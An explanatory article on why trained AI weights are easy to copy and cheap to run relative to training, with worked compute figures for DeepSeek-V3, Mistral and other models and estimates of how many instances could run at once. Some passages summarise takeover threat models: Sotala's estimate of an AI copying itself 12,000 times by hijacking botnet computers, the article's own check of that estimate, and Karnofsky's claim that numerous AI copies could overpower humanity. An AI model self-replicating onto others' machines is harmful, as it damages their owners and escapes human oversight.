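# Copyable weights, cheap inference and many parallel instances: will future AI keep them?

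## What does it mean to copy a trained model?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Its developer trains it once, using a very large amount of computation, and the result is a file of numbers that any computer can copy exactly. Anyone with the file and suitable machines can run many instances of the model at once. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, calls this the "train-once-deploy-many" property and considers it a significant advantage of AI models over human intelligence. Higher computing requirements for inference, learning that continues after release, and new kinds of hardware could each weaken this property in future systems.

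### Weights, training and inference

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic. At each layer, the program multiplies the incoming numbers by other numbers, adds up the products, and passes the sums to the next layer. The multipliers are called weights, or parameters. The weights and the code that fixes the order of the operations together determine how the model responds. Language models work on tokens, units of text that are often part of a word.

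Training is the computation that sets the weights, which start out as random values. The training program runs a stretch of text through the network and compares the prediction for each next token with the actual token. It then calculates which direction to move each weight to improve the predictions slightly, and moves all of them a small step. For a large model, it repeats this over trillions of tokens. Later rounds of training adjust the weights in a similar way so that the model follows instructions or solves problems. The developer then saves the final weights.

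Inference means running the trained model to produce output. The weights now stay fixed. The program reads the text so far, calculates a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it and begins again. Engineers measure both training and inference in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers; inference takes roughly two for each weight in use and each token, a multiplication and an addition. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second, which is a speed and not an amount.)

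Everything a model learned in training is stored in its weights, so copying the weights copies all of it. Each copy is exact, so nothing is lost even when copies are made from other copies. The recipient also needs code to run the model, but for many models this is easy to get. For example, the French developer Mistral tells users of Mistral Small 4 to install vLLM, a free program for running language models, and then type a single command.

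### One copy, many instances

A copy is a duplicate of the weights, either on a disk or in the memory of a machine that runs the model. An instance is one running conversation or agent with its own context, the text it has read and written so far. People often use the two words interchangeably, but a hundred or more instances can share one loaded copy.

Many instances can share one copy of the weights through batching. To produce a token, the chips have to read the weights from memory, and for a single conversation this takes longer than the arithmetic. The serving program therefore computes the next step of many conversations together, using each weight it reads for the whole group. Mistral's command for Mistral Small 4, a model with 119 billion parameters, loads one copy across two GPUs (the graphics processors on which most AI models run) and lets it handle up to 128 sequences, or streams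 of text such as conversations, at a time. This is a configured limit, not a measured load, and fewer long conversations fit than short ones because each instance needs memory for its own context. Still, a company that keeps the file on one disk and loads it on ten such servers has eleven copies, one on disk and ten in memory, and room for up to 1,280 instances.

Instances of one model share everything learned in training, but none has access to another's context unless a program passes text between them. What an instance reads does not change the weights, so if an operator ends a conversation and erases its context, whatever was particular to that instance is lost and the model is unchanged. The operator can also duplicate an instance by giving a second one the same context. The two start from the same point but usually diverge, because the choice of each token normally involves some chance.

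Epoch AI writes that developers commonly train frontier models on tens of thousands of GPUs, while each instance needs "only a few dozen" during inference. An instance here is a loaded copy of the model. Batching lets one copy handle many conversations at once, so each conversation needs far less hardware than a few dozen GPUs, and Epoch AI's comparison understates how many conversations a given stock of chips can support.

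### The size of the file

Mistral Large 4 is a good worked example because it is large, recent and open-weight, meaning that anyone may download the weights and run them. Mistral offered the model as a preview through its own service on 6 October 2026 and promised the weights by the end of the month. The news.at article *Mistral Large 4* reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models, since 29 October. Mistral's documentation also lists the model as open-weight and generally available.

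The model has about 1 trillion parameters, but only about 52 billion are active for a given token because of a design called a mixture of experts. Parts of the network consist of 128 specialised sub-networks, the "experts", and at each step the model uses only four of them, along with one expert that is always active. The number of active parameters determines how much arithmetic each token requires. The size of the file depends on the total, since any of the experts may be needed for the next token.

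The file's size depends on how precisely it records each weight. Two bytes per weight is common, as is compressing to one, and half a byte is possible but may reduce the model's quality. The transfer time in seconds is the file's size in bits (weights × bytes per weight × 8) divided by the line's speed in bits per second. For 1 trillion weights, this gives the following results.

| Bytes per weight | File size | Time at 10 gigabits a second | Time at 1 gigabit a second |
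|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 TB | 27 minutes | 4 hours 27 minutes |
| 1 | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 0.5 | 0.5 TB | 7 minutes | 1 hour 7 minutes |

These times assume a line that runs at full speed throughout, which real lines seldom do. Even so, at one byte per weight the whole model fits on a consumer drive, and a household connection of 100 megabits a second would download it within a day.

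Running the model is harder than copying it. According to news.at, every example in Mistral's description of the model uses eight GPUs, so someone with a perfect copy on a home drive would not have the hardware to run it.

### Why the weights are non-rival

Economists call a good non-rival if one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. A recipe is non-rival, and so are a model's weights, because a second company can download Mistral Large 4 without taking anything from the first. The GPUs and electricity needed to run the model are rival, since a chip in use for one company's work is not available for another's.

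Model weights are non-rival, but access to them can still be restricted. Mistral's licence lets others train the model further and use it commercially, but anyone who wants to offer it as a service to third parties needs a separate licence. Developers of closed models go further and keep the weights secret. These limits come from law or security rather than from the file itself, and they last only as long as the law or security holds.

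Human skill can't be copied the way a trained model can. The knowledge in a medical textbook is also non-rival, but performing surgery takes a surgeon, and each new surgeon has to go through the training again. In *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, Kaj Sotala (2012) wrote that a child takes nine months to gestate and close to two or even three decades to become productive, depending on the work. Raising one in the United States, he noted, cost on average between $216,000 and $252,000 over 18 years. He wrote that a digital mind can be copied very quickly, at no cost beyond access to the hardware that runs it.

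It follows that a developer can justify spending far more on training one model than anyone could spend on training one person, because every copy shares the benefit. Epoch AI turns this into a small piece of mathematics. Call the compute that goes into training T and the compute that goes into running the model I. For a given model, twice the inference compute runs twice as many copies and yields twice the output, so output is proportional to I. For many tasks there is also an exchange rate between the two: a developer who cuts training compute by a factor of 10 can make up the loss with 10^c times as much inference compute, for some constant c. The two assumptions together make output proportional to

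I × T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a developer with twice the chips can double both I and T and get four times the output. The formula reflects non-rivalry because T is not divided by the number of copies. By contrast, a school system with twice the budget can teach twice as many pupils or spend twice as much on each, but not both.

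Epoch AI itself points out limits to the formula. The tradeoff between training and inference typically holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and the fourfold figure ignores any fall in prices that a large increase in output might cause. It is also a strong assumption that twice as many copies do twice the work, since adding people to a late project may not speed it up proportionally.

### Three conditions

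"Train once, deploy many" bundles together three conditions:

1. It is possible to copy the learned state.
2. Running the system costs little relative to training it.
3. Enough compute exists to run many instances.

Each of these properties can fail while another holds. Geoffrey Hinton uses the term "mortal computation" for learning that depends on the quirks of a particular device's circuits. Such a device might be very cheap to run but impossible to copy. A model that needed months of computing for every answer would be as easy to copy as any other, but each answer might cost as much as a training run. And if a model were easy to copy and cheap to run relative to its training, but the world had only enough of the right chips to load a handful of copies, duplicating the file a thousand times would not let any more copies run.

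A skilled person meets the second condition but not the first. A surgeon's working day costs little compared with her years of training, but she can't be copied.

The second condition concerns the ratio between the cost of training and the cost of an answer, while the third depends on the absolute number of GPUs available. Even if a training run costs a hundred million times as much as an answer, few GPUs may be free to run copies. The third condition also depends on who has the copy. A developer that trained on tens of thousands of GPUs can use the same machines to run many copies. Someone who stole the file would have only the machines they could buy, rent or break into. A customer needs no machines, as long as the developer has some to spare. Mistral, for example, charges $2.10 per million tokens of output from Mistral Large 4, or roughly 750,000 English words.

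### Early writing on copyable minds

The idea is older than large language models. Much of the early work concerned whole brain emulations, or uploads, which are hypothetical programs that reproduce the workings of a particular human brain closely enough to do its owner's job. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), the economist Robin Hanson argued that uploads would multiply quickly because they could be copied fast and cheaply, and that wages would fall as a result while total wealth rose. In later accounts of his argument, employers keep making copies until a copy earns no more than the rent of the computer it runs on.

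In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, Carl Shulman (2010) considered how copying would affect the way emulations work and what they want. He pointed out that people's output varies a great deal with fatigue, boredom and distraction. An employer could save an emulation when it was working best, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour. He thought a larger gain would come from teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keeping the most successful as the template for the next generation, and deleting the rest.

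All this requires emulations that accept deletion. Shulman argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Regular deletion would also keep a group's motives uniform, since no copy would last long enough for its experiences to change its values much. In a talk that year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, he applied the argument to intelligent programs in general.

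Present language models partly fit this picture. Each new conversation starts from the same saved weights, and an operator can replace one instance with another without having to persuade it to stop. But an emulation's saved state would include the person's memories and loyalties up to the moment of saving, including anything learned on the job. A language model's weights contain what it learned in training. What an instance learns while working stays in its context, and the operator has to save that separately to keep it.

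Sotala's paper listed copyability among other advantages of digital minds, including faster hardware, self-modification and easier co-operation. He wrote that the usefulness of copying is limited by the supply of machines, since the maximum population of digital minds depends mainly on the amount of hardware available. He also warned of a hardware overhang, in which computers improve faster than the software for digital minds. The first such minds may then arrive in a world with far more computing power than they need, and could spread into it at once.

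He estimated that a single mind could make 12,000 copies of itself by breaking into other people's computers. He assumed that it could hack no more machines than the best malware authors of the day, that personal computers had become a hundred times as powerful, and that a mind needed 10^13 FLOPS. He seems to have started from the volunteer computing project Folding@home, which got about 10^15 FLOPS from 290,000 active clients, or roughly 3.4 billion FLOPS each. The largest botnet (a network of hijacked computers) that he cites had 350,000 machines. If each were a hundred times as powerful as a Folding@home client, together they would provide about 1.2 × 10^17 FLOPS, enough for 12,000 minds.

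The estimate counts only arithmetic. It would spread each mind over about 29 home computers connected by ordinary internet lines. GPUs that share a large language model must together hold all its weights in memory and exchange intermediate results for every token, over links many times faster than home internet. For a model built like Mistral Large 4, a botnet of home computers would therefore support far fewer working copies than its total FLOPS alone would allow.

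Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these arguments to a much wider readership. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, lists several software advantages of digital minds: easy editing, unlimited duplication, shared goals that follow from the duplication and, for some kinds of AI, shared memories. Shared goals follow less directly for language models, since two instances with identical weights can be given opposite tasks in their contexts. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) discussed the ethics of mass-produced minds and asked what would happen if such minds had superhumanly strong claims to resources and influence.

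## Why does training cost so much more than running?

Training a language model on one token of text takes only about three times as much computation as having the model produce one. A training run takes far more computation than an answer mainly because it involves far more tokens. A developer trains a large model on trillions of tokens, while an answer might take a thousand.

### The cost of one token

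A model with N active parameters needs about 2N FLOP to process one token, in what engineers call a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, which works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the error. *CWM* (2025), a report on an open-weight model for writing code, explains why the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. At each layer, the program calculates how the error depends on the weights and how it depends on the layer's inputs, and it needs the second result to continue to the previous layer. Each of these calculations takes about 2N FLOP over the whole network.

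Training therefore takes about 6N FLOP per token, the figure that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used to estimate the compute of their experiments. For a run on D tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6ND
- compute to generate one token ≈ 2N
- tokens that the same compute could generate ≈ 6ND / 2N = 3D

The model's size, N, cancels out, so the gap between training and running, measured in tokens of output, depends on how much text the developer used for training. Training a model on 10 trillion tokens takes as much compute as generating 30 trillion with it. Reading a prompt also takes about 2N operations per token, so the 30 trillion can include tokens read as well as tokens written.

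### DeepSeek-V3 as an example

Many leading developers keep N and D secret. The Chinese company DeepSeek published both for DeepSeek-V3, a model it released in December 2024. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formulas give:

- training: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP
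- one token of output: 2 × 37 billion = 7.4 × 10^10 FLOP
- ratio: about 44 trillion tokens

The training run used as much compute as generating 44 billion answers of a thousand tokens each. Epoch AI's dataset of open models estimates the training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost the same as the estimate used here.

The run took 2.788 million GPU-hours on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $5.576 million, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. Nearly all of this went on pre-training, the initial training on general text that the 6ND figure covers.

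The $5.576 million leaves out earlier research and trial runs, which can cost much more than the final run. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated how much of three companies' research and development compute spending went to the final training of released models. The share was 9.6% at OpenAI in 2024, 22.6% at the Chinese company MiniMax and 12.3% at its competitor Z.ai. These estimates have wide error bars, and they measure money, not FLOP. The final run's share of FLOP is probably higher, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often. Still, 6ND seems to underestimate the computation needed to develop a new model, and someone who copies the weights doesn't have to repeat any of that computation.

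### How the gap changes as models grow

The table applies the formulas to five models, using Epoch AI's figures for parameters and tokens. Llama is Meta's series of models, and Kimi K2 is from the Chinese company Moonshot.

| Model | Active parameters (N) | Training tokens (D) | D / N | Training compute (6ND) | Equivalent output (3D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10^23 | 4.2 trillion tokens |
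| Llama 2-7B, July 2023 | 7 billion | 2 trillion | 286 | 8.4 × 10^22 | 6 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1-405B, July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 39 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 47 trillion tokens |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 400 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 44 trillion tokens |
| Kimi K2, July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 484 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 47 trillion tokens |

Llama 3.1-405B took more than ten times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, but it also takes more compute to run, in roughly the same proportion. The gap between training and running is almost the same for both models because their developers used about the same amount of training text. The gap widens only when the amount of training text, D, grows.

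How fast D grows depends on how developers divide a bigger budget between a larger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues concluded in 2020 that most of the extra budget should go into the model, and that the best D grows only as the 0.27th power of training compute. A thousandfold increase in compute would call for about 6.5 times as much text. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow at about the same rate, and trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter to demonstrate this. Under their rule, D grows as the square root of compute, so the same thousandfold increase would widen the gap about 32 times.

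This rule also explains a shortcut from Epoch AI. In *Trading off compute in training and inference*, Villalobos and Atkinson (2023) state that one inference takes roughly the square root of the training compute. One inference here is a single forward pass, which yields one token, not a whole answer. Their example is OpenAI's GPT-3, which took 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train and takes 3 × 10^11 per token, so training it used as much compute as about 10^12 inferences. The square root of 3 × 10^23 is 5.5 × 10^11, less than twice the actual compute per token.

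To derive the shortcut, let r be the number of training tokens per parameter, so that D = rN. Training compute is then T = 6rN², which makes N equal to √(T / 6r), and the cost of a token is

2N = √(2 / 3r) × √T

With r fixed, the compute needed per token rises with the square root of training compute. A training run 100 times as large produces a model that uses 10 times as much compute per token, so the ratio of training compute to compute per token grows tenfold. The factor in front of √T is about 0.18 at Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter and 0.04 at DeepSeek-V3's 400, so for recent models the shortcut of using √T alone overstates the compute per token by a factor of up to 25 or so. The factor is anywhere near 1 only because of the choice of units, and it would be quite different if engineers counted in billions of FLOP.

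The last two models in the table are mixtures of experts, and their high ratios count only active parameters. If all 671 billion of its parameters are counted, DeepSeek-V3 had only 22 training tokens per parameter, close to Chinchilla's figure.

### What the formulas leave out

Language models use an operation called attention to relate each token to the earlier ones in its context, and its cost grows with the length of the context. Kaplan and colleagues give the full cost of a forward pass as

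2N + 2 × layers × context length × width

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent a token as it passes through the layers. For a network of the shape they treat as standard, N is 12 × layers × width². Attention then adds a fraction equal to the context length divided by 12 times the width, averaged over the tokens in the context. With a width of 10,000, a context of 1,024 tokens adds less than 1%, while a context of 120,000 tokens doubles the cost. Larger models suffer less: *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) shows that for networks of fixed proportions the addition shrinks with the cube root of N, so a model eight times as large has half the overhead.

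Long contexts narrow the gap, because developers do most of their training on shorter stretches of text. DeepSeek used only about 4% of DeepSeek-V3's training GPU-hours to extend its context, first to 32,000 tokens and then to 128,000. Running the model with a full context therefore takes more attention computation per token than most of its training did.

Counting FLOP also leaves out the time that chips spend reading memory. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 has to read 37 billion bytes to generate a token for a single conversation, and it does 74 billion operations with them. That is two operations per byte, while a modern GPU can perform hundreds in the time it takes to read one byte. In training, the whole text is available in advance, so the program can process thousands of tokens each time it reads the weights. The model can process a prompt the same way, but it has to generate an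 answer one token at a time, so the operator must batch many conversations together to keep the chips busy.

Batching recovers much of the lost efficiency, but usually not all of it. Denain and Wu assume that pre-training uses 15% to 35% of a GPU's peak speed, and that work that is mostly inference uses less. Even if generation ran at a third of the efficiency of training, DeepSeek-V3's training run would still take as many GPU-hours as generating about 15 trillion tokens, instead of 44 trillion.

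Reinforcement learning makes inference part of training. Developers use it to teach models to solve problems. The model writes many attempts, a program or another model scores them, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely. Each token of an attempt takes 2N operations to generate and, if the developer trains the model on it once, another 6N for the forward and backward passes. Other models may also have to process it. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) therefore counts the compute for generation separately, alongside the passes of a reward model, which scores attempts, and a value model, which estimates how well an attempt will turn out.

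By this count, generation makes up a quarter of the FLOP. It makes up half of the GPU time if it runs a third as efficiently as the learning step, and more if the developer discards some attempts before that step. Reinforcement learning does not close the gap between training and running, because training on an attempt still takes at least four times as much compute as generating it. But anything that makes inference more expensive also makes this part of training more expensive. The effect was negligible in DeepSeek-V3, where all training after the context extension, including reinforcement learning, took 5,000 GPU-hours, or less than 0.2% of the total.

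### Trading training for inference

So far N and D have been fixed, but a developer chooses them, and can often reach the same performance by spending more on training and less on inference, or the reverse. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's economic model of AI automation, treats this as a trade-off between a fixed cost and a variable one, since the developer pays for training once and for inference at every use.

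Overtraining means training a smaller model on more text than would be best for the training budget alone. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the loss, a measure of a model's average prediction error, with the formula

L = E + A / N^a + B / D^b

where E is an error that no model can avoid, and A, B, a and b are constants. Reducing N makes the second term larger, and increasing D makes the third smaller, so a developer can hold the loss steady while shrinking the model. Villalobos and Atkinson calculated that this can cut the cost of inference to about a fifth, in exchange for roughly 16 times as much training compute. A model a fifth of the size with 16 times the compute sees 80 times as much text, so the gap between training and running grows 80-fold. Beyond some point the method fails, because the second term alone exceeds the target and no amount of text can compensate.

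Whether overtraining saves compute overall depends on how much the model is used. Villalobos and Atkinson imagine 300 million people who each send one query a day, with 1,000 tokens per query. In a year the model would process 110 trillion tokens. Training a model of GPT-3's size compute-optimally takes 3.5 trillion tokens, which uses as much compute as processing about 10 trillion tokens at inference, so a year of running the model takes about ten times as much compute as training it. The developer should then overtrain, but not to the limit. At the limit, training would take sixteen times as much compute and inference a fifth as much, for a total of about 190 trillion token-equivalents, compared with 120 trillion without overtraining. The first small reductions in model size are the most efficient, because near the compute-optimal point a slightly smaller model needs hardly any extra training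 compute.

Pruning and distillation also use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. In the pruning method Villalobos and Atkinson studied, the developer trains a network, removes the smallest 20% of its weights, resets the rest to their starting values, and repeats the process. Reducing the network to a tenth of its original weights takes about 4.5 times the original training compute. The data came from image-recognition networks, and Villalobos and Atkinson doubted that pruning would scale as well on harder tasks or for models that generate text.

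In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. This can greatly reduce the compute needed to train the small model, though it adds to the total if the developer also has to train the larger one. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) advised regulators to assume that reusing a model in this or similar ways can save up to about 90% of the training compute. They were concerned because laws such as the European Union's AI Act use training compute to determine which models need closer scrutiny.

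Repeated sampling does the opposite, using more inference to make up for less training. The operator has the model write many answers and keeps the best. With DeepMind's program-writing system AlphaCode, about 30 times as much inference could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. Inference can replace much more training when a computer can easily check each answer, by running a program against tests or verifying a formal proof. Villalobos and Atkinson estimated that a millionfold increase in inference could then replace a thousandfold increase in training. They had low confidence in this figure, which came from extending a fitted curve over twice the range of the data. On an easier set of mathematics problems, more samples eventually stopped helping.

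Game-playing programs can search more, examining more possible continuations before each move. Villalobos and Atkinson tested whether extra search could make up for less training in agents for the board game Hex. Weaker agents needed a little over 40 times as much search to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute, while stronger ones could make up for a fortyfold cut with about 13 times as much. Extra search stopped making up for reduced training as the agents approached perfect play.

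Developers can combine these methods, but the savings often overlap. Overtraining and pruning, for example, both make the model smaller. Villalobos and Atkinson expected combinations to save a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most, except where answers are easy to check. They had no usable data on chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and they wrote before developers began training models to reason at length in this way. In 2025 Pistillo and Villalobos gave similar figures of 100 to 1,000 times more inference for about 100 times less training, with a wider range in mathematics and coding. *GATE* assumes that if a task is too complex for the trained model, no affordable amount of extra inference will be enough, and the developer has to train a larger one.

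### Increasing returns

The exchange between training and inference is what gives Epoch AI its formula for output, I × T^c, with I for inference compute and T for training compute. To derive it, write output as f(T, I). For any given model, output is proportional to I:

f(T, I) = g(T) × I

The exchange rate means that a developer can divide training compute by any factor x, multiply inference compute by x^c, and get the same output:

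f(T, I) = f(T / x, I × x^c)

This holds for every x, so we can set x = T. The right-hand side is then f(1, I × T^c), which equals g(1) × I × T^c by the first equation. Since g(1) is a constant, output is proportional to I × T^c.

Epoch AI illustrates the result with c = 1 and a developer that uses 10^26 FLOP for training and the same for inference. Doubling inference alone doubles the output and raises the total to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Doubling training alone also doubles the output for the same total, because each unit of inference then achieves twice as much. Doubling both quadruples the output and takes 4 × 10^26 FLOP, twice the original total.

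The fourfold figure depends on c, and the techniques above imply different values. If overtraining cuts inference fivefold for 16 times the training, c is about 0.6, and doubling both budgets triples output. The exchange that Pistillo and Villalobos describe implies a c between 1 and 1.5, so doubling both would multiply output by four to nearly six. Output more than doubles for any positive c. Economists call this increasing returns to scale, meaning that output grows by a larger factor than the inputs.

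Research works similarly in human economies, since a discovery can raise everyone's productivity. Epoch AI argues that AI systems would benefit from both research and replication, while human workers benefit only from research. To show how strong the effect could be, it describes an imaginary economy in which AI systems manufacture the chips they run on. A fixed share of the chips goes to training and the rest to making more chips. Whenever the stock of chips doubles, accumulated training compute roughly doubles and the growth rate rises by a factor of 2^c, so growth keeps accelerating. Epoch AI calls many of the assumptions unrealistic: that chips never wear out, that all output goes into more chips, and that output rises in proportion to the number of AI workers.

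Training and inference can replace each other only within limits, but Epoch AI argues that this is enough. A developer that doubles both leaves the ratio between them unchanged, so the exchange has to work only while that ratio stays within certain bounds. The minimum computation a task requires sets a harder limit. No model can produce an original token with less than about one FLOP, yet if output always grew faster than the stock of chips, the compute per token would eventually fall below that. Epoch AI concludes that for any task there must be some amount of training beyond which more brings no real improvement, and that increasing returns stop after some number of doublings, which it does not specify.

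### Why total spending on each should be similar

A single inference takes a tiny fraction of the compute of a training run, but a popular model performs a vast number of inferences. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* cites a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company was generating around 100 billion tokens a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Developers were then training models on around 10 trillion tokens, each of which took three times as much compute as a generated token. Training and inference therefore used about the same amount of compute, and Epoch AI argues that this was not a coincidence.

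Suppose a developer uses 1 unit of compute for training and 100 for inference, and can cut either one tenfold by increasing the other tenfold, with no change in performance for users. If it raises training to 10 units, inference falls to 10, and the total falls from 101 to 20. A developer that uses too much compute for training can reduce its total by doing the reverse, so the total is lowest when compute is split equally between the two.

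An uneven trade-off between training and inference makes the best split of compute uneven too, but only moderately. If cutting training compute tenfold takes 10^c times as much inference to compensate, the developer should use a fraction c / (1 + c) of its compute for training. This fraction also maximizes output in the formula I × T^c, where I is inference compute, T is training compute and their total is fixed. With c = 2, the best division of 300 units is 200 for training and 100 for inference. One share would be more than ten times the other only if c were above 10 or below 0.1, far from any of the estimates.

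This argument holds only if developers can still use more compute in training to reduce the compute needed for inference. If they have already overtrained and pruned their models as far as is useful, and demand keeps growing, inference could come to use most of the compute. Epoch AI considers this the most likely way its conclusion could be wrong. It also notes that developers cannot predict demand precisely, that memory bandwidth may limit inference more than training, and that compute bought later is cheaper, which favours inference.

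Company spending gives mixed support to the idea that training costs much more than running. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute and $2.7 billion on inference, though it calls the figures somewhat speculative. MiniMax spent $142 million on research and development compute and $38 million on inference in the first nine months of that year. Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million on the same two categories in the first half, a ratio of 20 to 1.

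However, these research budgets include experiments as well as final training runs. If Denain and Wu's shares are right, MiniMax spent about $32 million on final runs in a year, close to its inference bill. Z.ai spent about $27 million, three times its $9 million for half a year of inference rather than twenty times. The comparison is rough because the periods don't match exactly. Whether experiments belong on the training side of the argument is also debatable. They are a fixed cost, like training, and some of them help make inference cheaper.

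More recent figures for Anthropic are further from an equal split. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving customers. Serving made up at most 27% of the total, down from 44% a year earlier. Anthropic reported that customers wanted more compute than it had, so a shortage of chips may have held the serving share down. The split also understates how much of the computation is inference, because the rest of the money paid not only for training and research but also for Anthropic's own use of Claude, and reinforcement learning requires the model to generate text on a large scale.

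## How many instances can run at once, and what do they add?

Training DeepSeek-V3 took as much compute as generating about 44 trillion tokens with it. An instance that writes 10 tokens a second without pause produces about 315 million tokens a year, so 44 trillion tokens amount to 140,000 instance-years. The number of instances that can run at once also depends on how fast the available chips can generate tokens. The training run used 2,048 GPUs for about 57 days. If the same GPUs could generate text as efficiently as they trained the model, they would produce the 44 trillion tokens in another 57 days, with about 900,000 instances running at a time.

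### What real servers achieve

GPUs are less efficient at generating text than at training, and figures from DeepSeek's public service show how much less. DeepSeek's *Day 6* (2025) covers 24 hours when the company ran DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning model R1 on servers with eight H800 GPUs each, the same chip it had used in training. While generating, a server produced about 14,800 tokens a second, and each user's text arrived at 20 to 22 tokens a second. One server therefore generated about 700 streams of text at once.

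The training cluster's GPUs would fill 256 such servers, which together could generate 3.8 million tokens a second. That is enough for about 180,000 streams at the speed DeepSeek's users got, or 380,000 streams at 10 tokens a second if the servers had memory for twice as many contexts. The larger number is a little over 40% of the ideal figure.

The 180,000 streams would share only about 14 loaded copies of the model. DeepSeek spreads each copy over 18 servers for generation, so each of the 144 GPUs holds only a few of the experts in every layer. Each token uses only 8 of a layer's 256 specialised experts, so in a small batch most experts would process very few tokens. With some 12,700 streams on one copy, each expert gets hundreds of tokens at every step, enough to justify reading its weights. Aleph Alpha's *DeepSeek Inference Theoretical Model* (2025) adds that GPUs arranged this way don't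 have to exchange intermediate results, as they would if several of them split a single multiplication. A small operator can't batch on this scale, so it gets fewer streams from each GPU. At one byte per weight, DeepSeek-V3 doesn't even fit in the 640 GB of memory on a single H800 server.

For traffic like DeepSeek's, 180,000 is an upper bound, because it assumes that every server is generating text, while in practice some have to read the prompts. During the 24 hours, users sent 608 billion tokens and received 168 billion. At the speeds DeepSeek gives, reading took about 95 servers on average and writing about 131, which closely matches the reported average of 227 servers in use. Averaged over all of them, output was about 8,600 tokens a second per server, and at that rate the training cluster could keep only about 105,000 streams going. Reading would have taken more servers if DeepSeek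 had not stored the results for 56% of the input tokens, which came from text its servers had already processed.

Longer contexts would lower the number further. The average output token in DeepSeek's service had about 5,000 tokens of context behind it, while an agent that works for hours can accumulate many times that. If memory for contexts limits the batch, ten times the context leaves room for a tenth of the streams. But agents often wait for a program to finish or a website to respond, and an operator can store their contexts elsewhere in the meantime. A cluster can therefore host more agents than it can generate text for at once.

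DeepSeek's throughput is not exceptional. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a test of free serving software on 12 servers with eight H100 GPUs each. Each server generated 22,300 tokens a second, about 50% more than DeepSeek's, though the prompts were only 2,000 tokens long.

### Estimates for future models

Holden Karnofsky published the best-known estimate of how many copies could run at once in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes. He argued that AI systems no more capable than people could overpower humanity through sheer numbers. His figures came from a report by Ajeya Cotra, which estimates the compute needed for human-level AI from comparisons with the brain. Karnofsky assumed that such a system would take 10^30 FLOP to train and 10^14 FLOP per second to run. The training compute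 could then run it for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The developer could therefore run several hundred million copies for a year each, which Karnofsky compared to 5–10% of the world's working-age population. He expected the number to grow as the systems earned money for more hardware and found ways to use it more efficiently.

The result depends heavily on how much compute it takes to run one copy. Karnofsky uses 10^14 FLOP per second, a tenth of Cotra's central estimate. With her central estimate, the same training compute would support about 32 million copies. He notes that using all of her central estimates would raise his total, because her estimate of training compute is also higher.

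Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, started from language models instead. In *What will GPT-2030 look like?* (2023) he calculated that GPT-3's training compute was enough for 9 × 10^11 forward passes. He put human thinking at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens, which makes this equivalent to 3,400 years of thought. For 2030 he projected a training run of 10^28 FLOP, about 33,000 times GPT-3's. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a run of that size would widen the gap between training and running about 180-fold. He added a factor of four because GPT-3 was four times too large for its training budget. That gives about 2.5 million years of work. Steinhardt then lowered the 180 to 100, since developers may run short of text, and settled on 1.8 million years, with a range of 400,000 to 10 million. (His rounded factors multiply to about 1.4 million.)

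This estimate depends most on the supply of training text. Steinhardt calculated that if good text were a hard limit, the gap would grow only 8-fold, leaving about 110,000 years of work. If developers made up the shortage with text generated by models, the gap might grow 300-fold, giving about 4 million years. His uncertainty about training compute matters less, because the estimate depends only on the square root of that compute. By his measure, DeepSeek-V3's training compute was equivalent to about 170,000 years of human thought. To reach 1.8 million years, a model would need about 160 trillion training tokens, more than ten times as many as DeepSeek-V3 used.

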